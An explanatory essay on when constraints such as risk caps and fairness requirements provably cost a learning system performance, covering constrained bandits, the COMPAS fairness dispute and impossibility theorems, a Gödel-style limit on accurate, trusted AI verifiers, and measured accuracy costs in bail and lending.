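# When constraints on learning systems provably cost performance and when they are free

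## What a constraint on a learner can cost

In machine learning, a learner is a program that uses data or trial and error to choose how it behaves, such as a classifier that sorts loan applications, a robot controller or a language model. Its designers score it with a performance measure, such as the share of correct predictions or the average reward per decision, and the learner searches for behaviour that scores well. A constraint is a condition that the behaviour must meet whatever its score. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, list fairness, robustness, privacy and safety among the requirements that designers impose on prediction systems. Systems that act over time face similar limits on risk and resource use.

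In some settings, a constraint on a learner provably lowers performance: no system that meets it can perform as well as one that ignores it. In other settings, the constraint only slows learning, has no effect, or even helps. The difference matters to whoever sets the constraints and to rival developers deciding whether to accept them.

### Why a constraint cannot raise the best score

A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions, and the feasible set is the set of policies that meet the constraint. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe write the general optimisation problem as minimising one function while keeping several others at or below fixed limits. Maximising a reward fits this form because it is the same as minimising the reward's negative.

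A constraint only removes policies from the learner's options, so the best remaining policy cannot score higher than the best policy overall. In symbols, if the set F of policies that meet the constraint (the feasible set) is a subset of the set Π of all policies, then the maximum score over F is at most the maximum over Π. Adding another constraint can lower the best score further or leave it unchanged. A constraint leaves the best score unchanged exactly when some top-scoring policy already meets it, and it is then called slack. Otherwise, it is binding.

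This set-inclusion argument assumes nothing about the data, the model or the kind of constraint, which is probably why people so readily believe that safety or fairness reduces performance. The argument has two gaps.

The argument compares the best achievable scores with and without the constraint, but a real learner may not reach them. Boyd and Vandenberghe note that methods for general optimisation problems may run for a very long time or miss the solution. Fast local methods find the best point in a neighbourhood but don't show how far it is from the best point overall. If an unconstrained search would have stalled at a mediocre policy, a constraint that rules out that neighbourhood can leave the learner better off. A constraint can also make the search much worse. In one of Boyd and Vandenberghe's examples, the power of many lamps must be set so that they light a surface evenly. Requiring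 that no ten lamps draw more than half the total power leaves the problem easy, but requiring that no more than half the lamps be on makes it extremely difficult, even though the two rules look alike to an untrained eye.

The other gap is that the inequality holds only for the measure the learner maximises, which may not be what people care about. An advertising system can maximise clicks, but Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, point out that clicks are rarely the real objective, since user satisfaction, diversity and fairness matter too. A constraint that lowers the click rate may raise the system's total value. Faulty labels in the data can also make a helpful fairness constraint appear to reduce performance.

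### Three costs and several meanings of "free"

The worst outcome is incompatibility, where the feasible set is empty because no system meets all the requirements at once. More data or computing power cannot help, so someone has to relax a requirement.

If at least one system satisfies the constraint, the constraint may still lower the best achievable performance. The reduction is the performance gap between the best system overall and the best feasible system, assuming the learner has unlimited data. It is never negative, because the feasible systems are a subset of all systems, and it is zero when the constraint is slack.

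The cost of learning is the extra data, trials, computation or lost reward that a constraint adds on the way to a good system. This cost is negative when the constraint makes learning faster. It can't be inferred from the cost at the optimum, since a slack constraint may take many trials to check and a binding one may simplify the search. The "alignment tax", meaning the performance, time or money that a developer gives up to make an AI system safe, includes both costs.

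Anyone claiming that a constraint is free therefore has to specify which performance measure it leaves unharmed, and how precisely that holds. Some results hold exactly. Others hold up to constant factors, which means that the constrained learner never needs more than some fixed multiple of what the unconstrained learner needs, however large the problem grows. That multiple could be 1.1 or 50, a difference that matters to a developer paying for the resources. Still others hold only in a limit, for instance as the permitted chance of error goes to zero.

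### Two actions and a cap on risk

Suppose a learner has two actions. Action A brings a reward of 1 and carries a 0.3 risk, such as the chance of an accident. Action B brings a reward of 0.6 and carries a 0.1 risk. If the learner chooses A with probability p and B otherwise, its average reward is 0.6 + 0.4p and its average risk is 0.1 + 0.2p. With no constraint, it always chooses A and earns 1.

A cap on the average risk can be slack, binding or infeasible. A cap of 0.35 is slack because A already meets it, so it is free at the optimum. A cap of 0.2 is binding. The average risk is 0.1 + 0.2p, so the learner can raise p only to 0.5. The best feasible policy is therefore an even mix of A and B with a reward of 0.8, which is 0.2 lower than the optimum without the cap. A cap of 0.05 is infeasible because even B on its own has a risk of 0.1.

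For caps on risk between 0.1 and 0.3, the best reward is 0.4 plus twice the cap, so tightening the cap by 0.01 lowers the best reward by 0.02. Plotted against each other, the risks and best rewards in this range form a Pareto frontier, a line on which neither safety nor reward can improve unless the other gets worse. The line's slope of 2 is the reward lost per unit of risk removed. Above 0.3, tightening the cap doesn't lower the best reward, and risk can't be reduced below 0.1.

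The reward lost per unit of tightening in the risk cap is called a Lagrange multiplier, and we can find it without drawing the frontier. We replace the hard cap with a penalty of λ per unit of risk above 0.2 and a bonus of λ per unit below. Action A then scores 1 − 0.1λ and B scores 0.6 + 0.1λ. The scores are equal when λ is 2, and both are then 0.8, the best reward under the cap.

The same calculations show why a fixed penalty is a poor substitute for a constraint. At any λ below 2, the learner always picks A and breaks the cap. At any λ above 2, it always picks B and gives up reward for more safety than the cap requires. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for constraints in deep learning, reports the same pattern in an experiment, where each fixed penalty either left the constraint violated or over-satisfied it and reduced accuracy. The alternative is to adjust the multiplier during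 training, raising it while the constraint is violated and lowering it when there is slack. In the two-action problem, this pushes the multiplier towards 2 from either side.

Even the correct multiplier λ does not determine the correct policy. At λ = 2, A, B and every mixture of them score 0.8, but only some of those policies respect the cap. Rahimi and colleagues describe the same problem in much larger models, where the multipliers determine only an average over several near-optimal predictors. This is why some earlier methods return a randomised predictor.

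Randomising reduces the reward lost to the constraint here. If the learner had to commit to a single action, a cap of 0.2 would leave only B, and the loss at the optimum would double to 0.4. The same would happen if the cap applied to each decision separately, since the even mix still takes the 0.3 risk half the time. The loss therefore depends a good deal on how the requirement is worded. *Pure Exploration in Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Carlsson, Basu and colleagues, 2023) gives a more severe example with eight actions. The best action earns 1.0, but under the paper's constraint the best policy is an even mix of two others that earn 0.3 and 0, for an average of 0.15.

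### Where the cost of learning comes from

So far the learner has known the risks. Suppose instead that it has to estimate them by trying each action and counting accidents.

The cap of 0.35 is slack, so it does not lower the best achievable performance, but the learner must now find out whether A satisfies it. To be reasonably sure that A's risk is below 0.35 when it is really 0.3, the learner needs an estimate with a margin of error of about 0.05. If the margin is two standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate), this takes about 340 trials of A, about 100 of which end in accidents.

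With the cap of 0.2, a cautious learner adds the margin of error to each estimated risk before it chooses a mix. After 100 trials of each action, if the observed accident rates happen to match the true ones, it treats A's risk as about 0.39 and B's as 0.16. It can then choose A only 17% of the time, for a reward of about 0.67. After 10,000 trials of each, it chooses A 46% of the time, for a reward of about 0.785. The shortfall from 0.8 arises because the learner has to estimate the risks, and it shrinks as data accumulate, but more data can't reduce the gap of 0.2 between 0.8 and the unconstrained reward of 1.

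Sample complexity, the usual measure of how much data a task takes, is the number of observations a learner needs to find, with a stated probability, a policy within a stated error of the best one. For learning from an existing dataset, *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020) shows that a class of models is learnable under constraints exactly when it is learnable without them, provided the policy only has to meet the constraints approximately. But Rahimi and colleagues point out that guarantees of this type depend on the safety margin, a property of the data rather than the learner, which measures how far the safest available policy exceeds the required level.

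When a learner gathers its own data by trying actions, a known constraint can raise or lower the number of trials it needs to find the best policy. One test problem from Carlsson and colleagues has five actions with average rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.95 and 0.8. Without constraints, the learner must tell 1 from 0.95, which takes many trials. The constraints limit the first two actions together to half of all choices, and the next two together to half. The best policy is then an even mix of the actions worth 1 and 0.95, so the learner doesn't need to know which of them is better, only that both beat 0.8. The smallest gap it must detect grows from 0.05 to 0.15, and the number of trials falls several-fold. Other constraints increase the number of trials because they bring a rival policy's reward closer to that of the best one.

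All this assumes that only the final policy must obey the constraint, as when engineers use powerful hardware to search for a policy that will run on a low-energy device. If the learner must also obey the constraint while it explores, the set-inclusion argument applies to exploration too. The learner then has fewer ways to gather data, so the minimum number of trials rises or stays the same.

An unknown constraint has to be estimated, and small errors can matter. *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Constraints* (Das and Basu, 2024) gives an example in which shifting a binding constraint by 0.005 changes the optimal policy and raises the sample complexity to tens of thousands. The paper analyses two algorithms. The guarantee for one exceeds the best rate for known constraints by a factor that grows as the tightest constraint gets closer to its limit. The other matches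 the known-constraint rate in the limit of very high confidence, so not knowing the constraint does not worsen the rate there. In experiments at ordinary confidence levels, estimating the constraints added very little to the sample complexity on a hard problem but a noticeable amount on an easy one.

Regret, unlike sample complexity, measures the reward a learner loses during the trials. Lattimore and Szepesvári define it as the total expected reward of a reference policy over n rounds minus the total that the learner collects. The reference policy determines which loss regret measures. Compared with always choosing A, a learner that plays the even mix from the start loses 0.2 per round, or 200 over 1,000 rounds, and the loss keeps growing with more rounds. Only the comparison with the best feasible policy isolates the reward lost to learning, and in that comparison the same learner has no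 regret.

An algorithm with low regret puts an upper limit on how hard a task is. Showing that some regret is unavoidable requires a lower bound, which is a proof that no algorithm can beat a stated figure on every problem in a class. The usual proof picks two problems whose best actions differ but whose data look almost the same. A learner that cannot tell them apart must do badly on at least one. Lattimore and Szepesvári calculate that when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, telling apart two averages that differ by Δ takes a number of observations that is large relative to 8/Δ². This quantity is 50 for a difference of 0.4 and 20,000 for a difference of 0.02. Making the two problems as hard to tell apart as possible leads to their theorem that, with k actions and n rounds, every algorithm has regret of at least a constant times √(kn) on some problem.

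The theorem doesn't show how common such problems are. The difference between two actions that makes a problem hardest shrinks as n grows, so the proof uses a different problem for each horizon. On any fixed problem, good algorithms have regret that grows only logarithmically with n. Similarly, a lower bound on the performance lost to a safety constraint applies to the hardest problem in the class, and the one a developer faces may be much easier.

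## Requirements that cannot all be met

In the two-action problem, a risk cap of 0.05 was infeasible because no available action was safe enough. Requirements can also be incompatible even when a system could easily meet each one alone. Two theorems cover such cases, one about risk scores that should treat two groups fairly and the other about AI systems that should be accurate, trusted and as capable as people.

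### The dispute over COMPAS

Many courts in the United States use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS, a score sold by the company Northpointe, rates defendants from 1 to 10. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and looked up who had a new arrest within two years. They treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Their counts for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants give these rates:

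| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Share of high scorers who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a high score | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders with a low score | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica based its charge of racial bias on the last two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a high score, and white defendants who reoffended were far more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to get a low score.

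*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) recounts the replies. Northpointe pointed out that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Other researchers showed that the same was true at each level of the score. Chouldechova confirmed both points and found that the gap in errors remained when only scores above 7 counted as high. The two sides mostly agreed on the numbers but disagreed about which ones measured fairness.

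*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building the dataset had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the first two rows of the table but has little effect on the error rates in the last two.

### Why calibration and balance conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, turned the dispute into a theorem. In their model, a scorer sees some features of each person and assigns a score between 0 and 1, possibly with some randomness. The positive class is everyone for whom the predicted outcome is true, such as the defendants who go on to reoffend, and the negative class is everyone else. The scorer should meet three conditions:

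- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, 30% of the people who score 0.3 belong to the positive class, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the positive class:** the average score of people in the positive class is the same in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** the average score of people in the negative class is the same in both groups.

Each of these requirements is hard to object to. Without calibration, a score of 0.3 means different things for different groups, which gives a judge a reason to take race into account when reading it. Without balance for the negative class, people who will not reoffend get higher scores in one group than in the other, although they have done nothing to deserve it.

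The proof needs only a little algebra. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who belong to the positive class. Let y be the average score in the positive class and x the average score in the negative class. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, because each set of people with the same score contains just the share of positives that the score predicts. So

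(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

The two balance conditions require both groups to have the same x and the same y. If the base rates differ, so does p/(1 − p), and the equation can hold in both groups only if 1 − y is zero. Then y is 1 and x is 0, so the scorer predicts every case perfectly.

If two groups have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and the positive class averages 0.6 in both, the equation fixes the average for the negative class at 0.4 in the first group and 0.1 in the second. A calibrated scorer can avoid this fourfold difference only by giving up balance for the positive class.

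The argument applies whether a judge or an algorithm produces the scores, however much data is available, and whether or not the scorer knows which group a person belongs to. It also applies outside criminal justice. If more women than men carry a disease, any imperfect test that estimates a person's chance of being a carrier must violate at least one of the three conditions.

The theorem's only two exceptions are perfect prediction and equal base rates. When base rates are equal, both groups have the same equation, and many pairs of x and y satisfy it. The simplest solution gives everyone the base rate as their score, which meets all three fairness conditions but does not help a judge distinguish between individuals.

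Requiring the three conditions to hold only approximately doesn't help much. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if all three hold to within a small relative error ε, then either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Their proof gives explicit bounds. For an error of 1%, either the base rates differ by at most about 0.105 or people in the positive class score at least 0.895 on average in both groups. For an error of 5%, the bound on the difference in base rates loosens to about 0.32, so the result doesn't constrain prediction for groups whose base rates are as close as those in the COMPAS data.

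The general bound has that weakness, but the equation for x is more informative. If the groups have base rates of 0.51 and 0.39, calibration is exact, and the average score for the positive class is the same in both groups, then the average scores for the negative class differ between the groups by a factor of about 1.6 at every level of accuracy below perfect.

### The same conflict with yes-or-no predictions

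A court that detains or releases people needs a yes-or-no decision, so Chouldechova studies what happens when everyone above a cutoff counts as high risk. Four quantities describe the result in each group:

- p is the base rate.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of high-risk people who belong to the positive class.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of the negative class rated high risk.
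- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of the positive class rated low risk.

Predictive parity means that PPV is the same in both groups, and error-rate balance means that FPR and FNR both are. To see how they are related, start with the people correctly rated high risk, who make up p(1 − FNR) of the group. They are a share PPV of everyone rated high risk, so the whole high-risk set is p(1 − FNR)/PPV of the group. The people in it by mistake are a share 1 − PPV of that set. Dividing their number by the size of the negative class, 1 − p, gives Chouldechova's identity:

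FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool produces no false positives or no true positives. Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.5, the tool correctly flags 400 of the 500 positives. Those 400 are 80% of everyone flagged, so it also flags 100 of the 500 negatives, for a false positive rate of 0.20. In a second group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.2, it correctly flags 160 of 200 positives and wrongly flags 40 of 800 negatives, for a rate of 0.05. The first group's rate is four times as high because p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate, is four times as large in that group.

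The identity holds for any set of counts, and applying it to ProPublica's shows how much of the COMPAS gap was unavoidable. If the tool had had the same PPV and FNR for black defendants as for white defendants, the black false positive rate would have been 38%, compared with the white rate of 23%. The actual black rate of 45% was higher mainly because COMPAS missed fewer reoffenders among black defendants. Unequal base rates therefore account for much of the gap but not all of it.

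ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported that the disparity is an inevitable result of how such formulas work. This is right for a formula that keeps predictive parity, but a court could choose to equalise something else. In the example with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, it could hold PPV at 0.8 and bring both false positive rates to 0.05. The tool would then have to miss 80% of the positives in the first group and 20% in the second. The court could also equalise both error rates and let a high score mean different things in different groups.

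The choice affects defendants' penalties. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone rated high risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Under that policy, the average penalty for people who do not reoffend differs between two groups by the difference in their false positive rates times the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties. With the COMPAS rates, a maximum of ten months and a minimum of zero, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two months more on average than their white counterparts.

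### Conflict with performance is a separate matter

Neither fairness theorem includes a performance measure. The three conditions cannot all be met, however much accuracy the court is willing to give up.

Greater accuracy reduces the conflict. In the equation for x, the gap between the groups is proportional to 1 − y, which is how far the scores of the positive class fall short of 1. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, raising y from 0.6 to 0.9 in both groups shrinks the gap in x from 0.3 to 0.075. Better data can therefore make a calibrated score both fairer and more accurate.

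Calibration may not conflict with performance. *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* shows that training without a fairness constraint tends to favour calibration over other notions of fairness. A calibration requirement barely restricts such a learner, while a balance requirement can force it to change. This may be part of why the maker of a risk score could defend it as calibrated without having given up accuracy.

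The reverse case, in which the requirements are compatible with each other but conflict with performance, can arise when base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues measure a scorer's loss by how far each person's score is from their true outcome. The loss is smallest when each set of people with the same features gets its own calibrated score. If that scorer violates balance, every scorer that meets all three conditions has a strictly higher loss, so the fairness conditions worsen the best achievable performance.

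Finding the best fair scorer can also be computationally hard. If everyone with the same features must get the same score, even deciding whether any fair scorer improves on giving everyone the base rate is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently.

### What relaxing one fairness requirement buys

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) compares two ways of relaxing the three conditions. The first gives up calibration and keeps both error rates equal. On three datasets (income, heart disease and reoffending), this method could match both error rates at least approximately, but a given score no longer meant the same thing in each group.

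The second keeps calibration and equalises only one measure of error, such as the average score of the negative class or a weighted sum of both kinds of error. This is possible more often, but it can require making predictions worse for the better-served group. Pleiss and colleagues assume that each group's scorer is already as good as the data allow, so they can't equalise by improving the worse-served group's predictions. Their algorithm instead picks some members of the better-served group at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. They prove that no calibrated method meeting the same constraint has lower error.

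Suppose again that the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2, but the scorer for the first group has improved, so that the group's positive class averages 0.85 and its negative class 0.15. The second group's averages are still 0.6 and 0.1. To raise the second group's negative-class average to 0.15, the algorithm gives half of that group a score of 0.2 regardless of their features. The negative classes now match, but the average for the second group's positive class falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The gap between the positive classes grows from 0.25 to 0.45, and nobody in the first group is better off.

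Sometimes even this is impossible. With the original averages of 0.4 and 0.1 for the negative classes, replacing every score in the second group with 0.2 would raise its average only to 0.2. That is the highest average a calibrated scorer can give this group's negative class, so it can't match the first group's 0.4. Pleiss and colleagues found the same problem with COMPAS. Matching the false positive measure of the worse-served group would have required scores for the other group that were less informative than its base rate alone.

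The other two datasets gave mixed results. Equalising false negatives between men and women in the income data was feasible, but it increased overall error and widened the gap in false positives. In the heart data, equalising a weighted cost between middle-aged and older adults required little change, because the costs were already nearly equal. When base rates differ, two calibrated scorers can have equal costs on two different measures only if both scorers are perfect.

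Relaxing a requirement thus makes it possible to meet the others in some cases, but doing so can still reduce performance substantially. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to settle for a weak version of both. For predicting reoffending, they think the most useful step would be to collect more data or better features for the group with the higher error. That would help the group without taking information away from anyone else.

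### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Many impossibility theorems concern subjects other than fairness between groups. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts those relevant to AI into five kinds by mechanism: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs and intractability. It places the fairness theorem among the trade-offs, where no option is best by every criterion. Under deduction it lists limits on what formal reasoning can establish, including Gödel's incompleteness theorems, about true statements that a formal system cannot prove, and Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

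Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, use the methods of Gödel and Turing to derive a conflict among three properties of an AI system. One of the tasks they consider is program verification. The system receives a program and answers that it is "well-behaved", meaning that it stops on every input, or "not well-behaved", or "don't know". They define the three properties as follows:

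- **Accuracy:** whenever the system gives an answer other than "don't know", the answer is correct.
- **Trust:** some set of people assume that the system is accurate.
- **Human-level reasoning:** the system has some chance of solving every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Their theorem is that no system has all three. To prove it, they build a program that refers to the system, which we can call A. In the simplest version, A involves no randomness and always finishes its work. The program, called G here, works like this:

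1. G runs A on G's own code.
2. If A outputs "well-behaved", G goes into an endless loop.
3. If A outputs anything else, G stops.

If A outputs "well-behaved", G loops forever, so that output is false and A is not accurate. An accurate A must therefore output something else, in which case G stops and is well-behaved. "Not well-behaved" would then also be false, so A can only output "don't know". But anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and conclude that G is well-behaved, which solves an instance that A cannot.

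In this simple version, a person could even do without trust by running A on G and watching it abstain. Trust matters more in the general version, where A may be random or run forever on some inputs. The program now takes two inputs, a program P and a record of a computation. It stops unless the record is a genuine run of A that ends by classifying P as well-behaved. Otherwise, it runs P on the same two inputs and returns something different from P's output.

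If A is accurate, this new program always stops, because it only runs programs that A has correctly declared well-behaved. But if a genuine record showed A declaring the new program well-behaved, then the program, given its own code and that record, would have to return something different from its own output, which is impossible. An accurate A therefore has no chance of giving the right answer about this program. People who assume that A is accurate can still prove that the program stops on every input, although they could never check them all by running it.

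Similar constructions work for planning, for finding a path through a network, and for time limits. For any limit of T steps, there is a program with a fixed-length proof that it does not stop within T steps, but an accurate system must itself run for almost T steps before giving that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to checking whether a program ever enters a "harmful" state, provided that the checking system always finishes and never enters such a state itself.

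### Calibrated systems

Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a weaker standard than zero error. They allow a system to answer at random and call it calibrated if, whenever it outputs "halts" with probability q for some program, the program's actual probability of halting is within 0.25 of q. The same applies to "does not halt", and a system that always abstains on a program meets the condition automatically.

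The program that defeats such a system runs it many times on the program's own code and compares how often the system outputs "halts" with how often a fair coin lands heads. The program identifies the more frequent of the two with 99% reliability using a bandit algorithm, which finds the best of several actions by trial and error. It then loops forever if "halts" is more frequent and stops if heads is more frequent.

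Every positive value of q then leads to a contradiction. If q is above 0.5, the program halts with probability at most 0.01, far less than the system's answers imply. If q is exactly 0.5, the comparison rarely finishes and the program halts with probability at most 0.1. If q is between 0 and 0.5, the program halts with probability at least 0.99, far more than the answers imply. So the system can never output "halts", even though the program halts at least 99% of the time.

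Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that the system must always abstain. Strictly, their definition also lets it output "does not halt" about a quarter of the time, but this doesn't help it solve the problem.

Calibration is a stricter requirement here than it was for risk scores. A calibrated risk score has to be right on average over everyone who receives it, so one badly misjudged person makes little difference. Panigrahy and Sharan require the frequencies to be right for each program separately. A program without randomness either halts on a given input or doesn't, so a system that outputs "halts" 60% of the time violates the condition whether or not the program halts. The theorem leaves open whether a system could be calibrated in the usual, average sense and also match human reasoning.

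### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem depends on zero error in every case, which real systems don't offer. A verifier that is wrong once in a billion programs isn't accurate by this definition, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Brcic and Yampolskiy similarly conclude in their survey that limits on deduction rule out complete guarantees of safety but that probabilistic guarantees remain attainable. The fairness theorem is much less sensitive to small errors, since approximate versions of its conditions still conflict.

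Allowing the system an occasional error takes it outside the theorem but doesn't help it with its own program G. If it answers "well-behaved", G loops and the answer is wrong. If it gives any other answer, G stops and the system has failed to call it well-behaved.

The treatment of trust is more questionable. People prove that G stops if A is accurate, and A could prove this too. People get further only because the definition of trust lets them assume that A is accurate and count what follows as a provably correct solution. If A made the same assumption about itself and answered "well-behaved", the answer would be false. Panigrahy and Sharan allow trust to rest on testing as well as proof, but a long record of correct answers only makes accuracy likely, so a proof that relies on that record is no more certain than the record itself.

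Any outside reasoner that can assume A's accuracy has this advantage, so a second AI system could certify G just as a person can. Panigrahy and Sharan note that developers could train a new version of A to solve the old program, but there would be another program that the new version couldn't solve. They distinguish their result from the older argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human minds can do things no machine can. A standard objection to that argument is that people can't be certain of their own soundness either.

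A system fails the definition of human-level reasoning if it misses a single instance that some human can provably solve. By that standard, a system that outperformed every mathematician on every problem except G would not be human-level. Panigrahy and Sharan defend the definition by analogy to chess, arguing that a system that struggled with positions most players find easy would lack some part of human ability. They also acknowledge that strong chess engines struggle with certain positions that experts find easy, but few people would call those engines worse than humans at chess.

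The theorem establishes very little about how much capability is lost. It guarantees that each system has at least one instance it can't solve, but gives no estimate of how common such instances are among the programs people want to verify. Panigrahy and Sharan say that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also speculate that programs that call the AI system may become plausible as systems become more general. Such a program causes the problem only if it also gets the system's verdict on its own code and then does the opposite. A developer can keep both accuracy and trust by letting the system answer "don't know" in such cases, and the loss on ordinary software could be zero.

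## The accuracy lost to a fairness constraint

A court can give two groups the same detention rate and the same error rates by detaining nobody. It can therefore always meet a requirement for equal rates, but the requirement may rule out the most accurate decisions and so lower the highest accuracy the court can achieve.

### One threshold for everyone

Suppose a lender knows each applicant's true probability p of repaying, given everything on the application. A prediction of repayment is right with probability p, and a prediction of default is right with probability 1 − p, so predicting repayment is more accurate exactly when p is above 0.5. This comparison depends only on the applicant's own p, and group membership matters only if it changes p, so the most accurate rule applies the same threshold to everyone.

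The same reasoning works when one kind of mistake is more harmful than the other. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) considers judges who detain or release defendants before trial. Detaining someone who would otherwise commit a violent crime with probability p prevents p crimes on average. If detaining a person does as much harm as c violent crimes, the net benefit is p − c. The best rule detains everyone whose p is at least c and releases everyone else.

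### Why equal rates need different thresholds

Demographic parity requires a rule to select the same share of each group. If a court must detain 30% of each group, it prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest 30% of each. When risk is distributed differently in the two groups, this means using a different risk cutoff for each. With a cutoff of 0.2 for black defendants and 0.1 for white defendants, for example, a defendant with a risk of 0.15 is released if black and detained if white. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a single cutoff satisfies a different idea of equality, in which everyone faces the same standard.

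Requiring equal false positive rates also leads to a threshold for each group. Suppose a rule detains some low-risk members of a group and releases some high-risk ones. Because low-risk people are less likely to offend, the court can release some of them and detain a larger number of high-risk people without changing the number of detainees who would not have offended. This keeps the false positive rate the same while detaining more people who would have offended. Such an improvement is always possible unless the rule already uses a threshold within each group.

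Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, propose a weaker requirement called equal opportunity. It applies only to people with the good outcome, so people who would repay a loan must have the same chance of getting one in each group. A lender can usually achieve this with one threshold per group. Equalized odds, their name for error-rate balance, also requires equal false positive rates, so the lender may have to choose at random between two thresholds within a group, which discards information about its members. The group with the least informative scores then limits how well the lender can do for every group.

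Two groups with equal base rates can still need different thresholds to equalize their detention rates or false positive rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulate two populations with the same average risk, one of which has more people at very high risk. A single threshold leads to more detentions in that population and a higher false positive rate.

Sometimes the rule can't see a person's group. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, show that the best rule then adjusts the threshold for each person, according to how strongly the other features indicate membership. For demographic parity, it selects a person when

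p − c − λ(g − k) > 0,

where g is the probability that the person belongs to the group in question, c is the ordinary threshold, k is a constant set by the fairness measure, and λ is a multiplier for the constraint. If the rule can see the group, g is always 0 or 1 and the formula reduces to one threshold per group. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends this kind of threshold correction to several sensitive features at once.

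### An example with two groups of 100

Suppose an employer must predict which applicants will succeed in a job. In group A, 50 people have a 0.8 chance of success and 50 have a 0.2 chance. In group B, 20 people have a 0.8 chance and 80 have a 0.2 chance. The most accurate rule selects everyone with a 0.8 chance. Each of its 200 decisions has a 0.8 chance of being right, so its expected accuracy is 80%. However, it selects 50% of group A and only 20% of group B.

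Demographic parity requires the employer to change 30 decisions. The employer can reject 30 strong applicants from A, accept 30 weak applicants from B, or do some of each. Each change replaces a decision that is correct with probability 0.8 with one that is correct with probability 0.2, which lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.6. The 30 changes lower it by 18, from 160 to 142, so accuracy falls from 80% to 71%. If the employer may leave a gap of 10 percentage points between the selection rates, 20 changes are enough and accuracy is 74%.

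Equal opportunity reduces accuracy less in this example. On average, 50 people in A would succeed and the best rule selects 40 of them, or 80%. In B, 32 would succeed and it selects 16, or 50%. The way to equalise these rates with the least loss of accuracy is to reject about 19 of A's strong applicants at random. This lowers A's rate to 50% and overall accuracy to about 74.4%, and nobody in B benefits. Raising B's rate instead would mean accepting weak applicants, few of whom would succeed, so each percentage point would reduce accuracy by about two and a half times as much.

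### Estimates from bail and lending

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the cost of three fairness requirements using records of 3,377 defendants from Broward County, the source of the COMPAS data. They trained their own model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. For each requirement, they found the thresholds that detained 30% of defendants and prevented the most violent crime. They then compared the result with a single threshold that also detained 30%:

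| Requirement | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees whom the single threshold would release |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

The single threshold, however, detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

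The percentages in the table are relative to the crime that released defendants commit under the single threshold. They assume a fixed detention rate, but a court could detain more people to offset some of the increase. The model learns from arrests, which may be a biased record of who commits crimes.

Hardt and colleagues made a similar comparison for lending, with 301,536 credit scores from 2003. Their lender profits from a loan if the chance of default is below 18%. The table shows how much of the maximum profit it keeps under each requirement:

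| Requirement | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same score cutoff for every race | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Even the race-blind cutoff loses a little profit, because the same score corresponds to different default rates in different groups. The most profitable rule applies a single threshold to the true probability of default, which means a different score cutoff for each race. The ranking of the requirements is more informative than the exact figures, because Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any of a person's accounts, which is far more common than a default on a particular new loan. They chose this measure partly to make the differences between the requirements easier to see.

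### A lower bound for demographic parity

These estimates depend on particular datasets. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that, for every dataset and algorithm, the error rates of two groups under demographic parity add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

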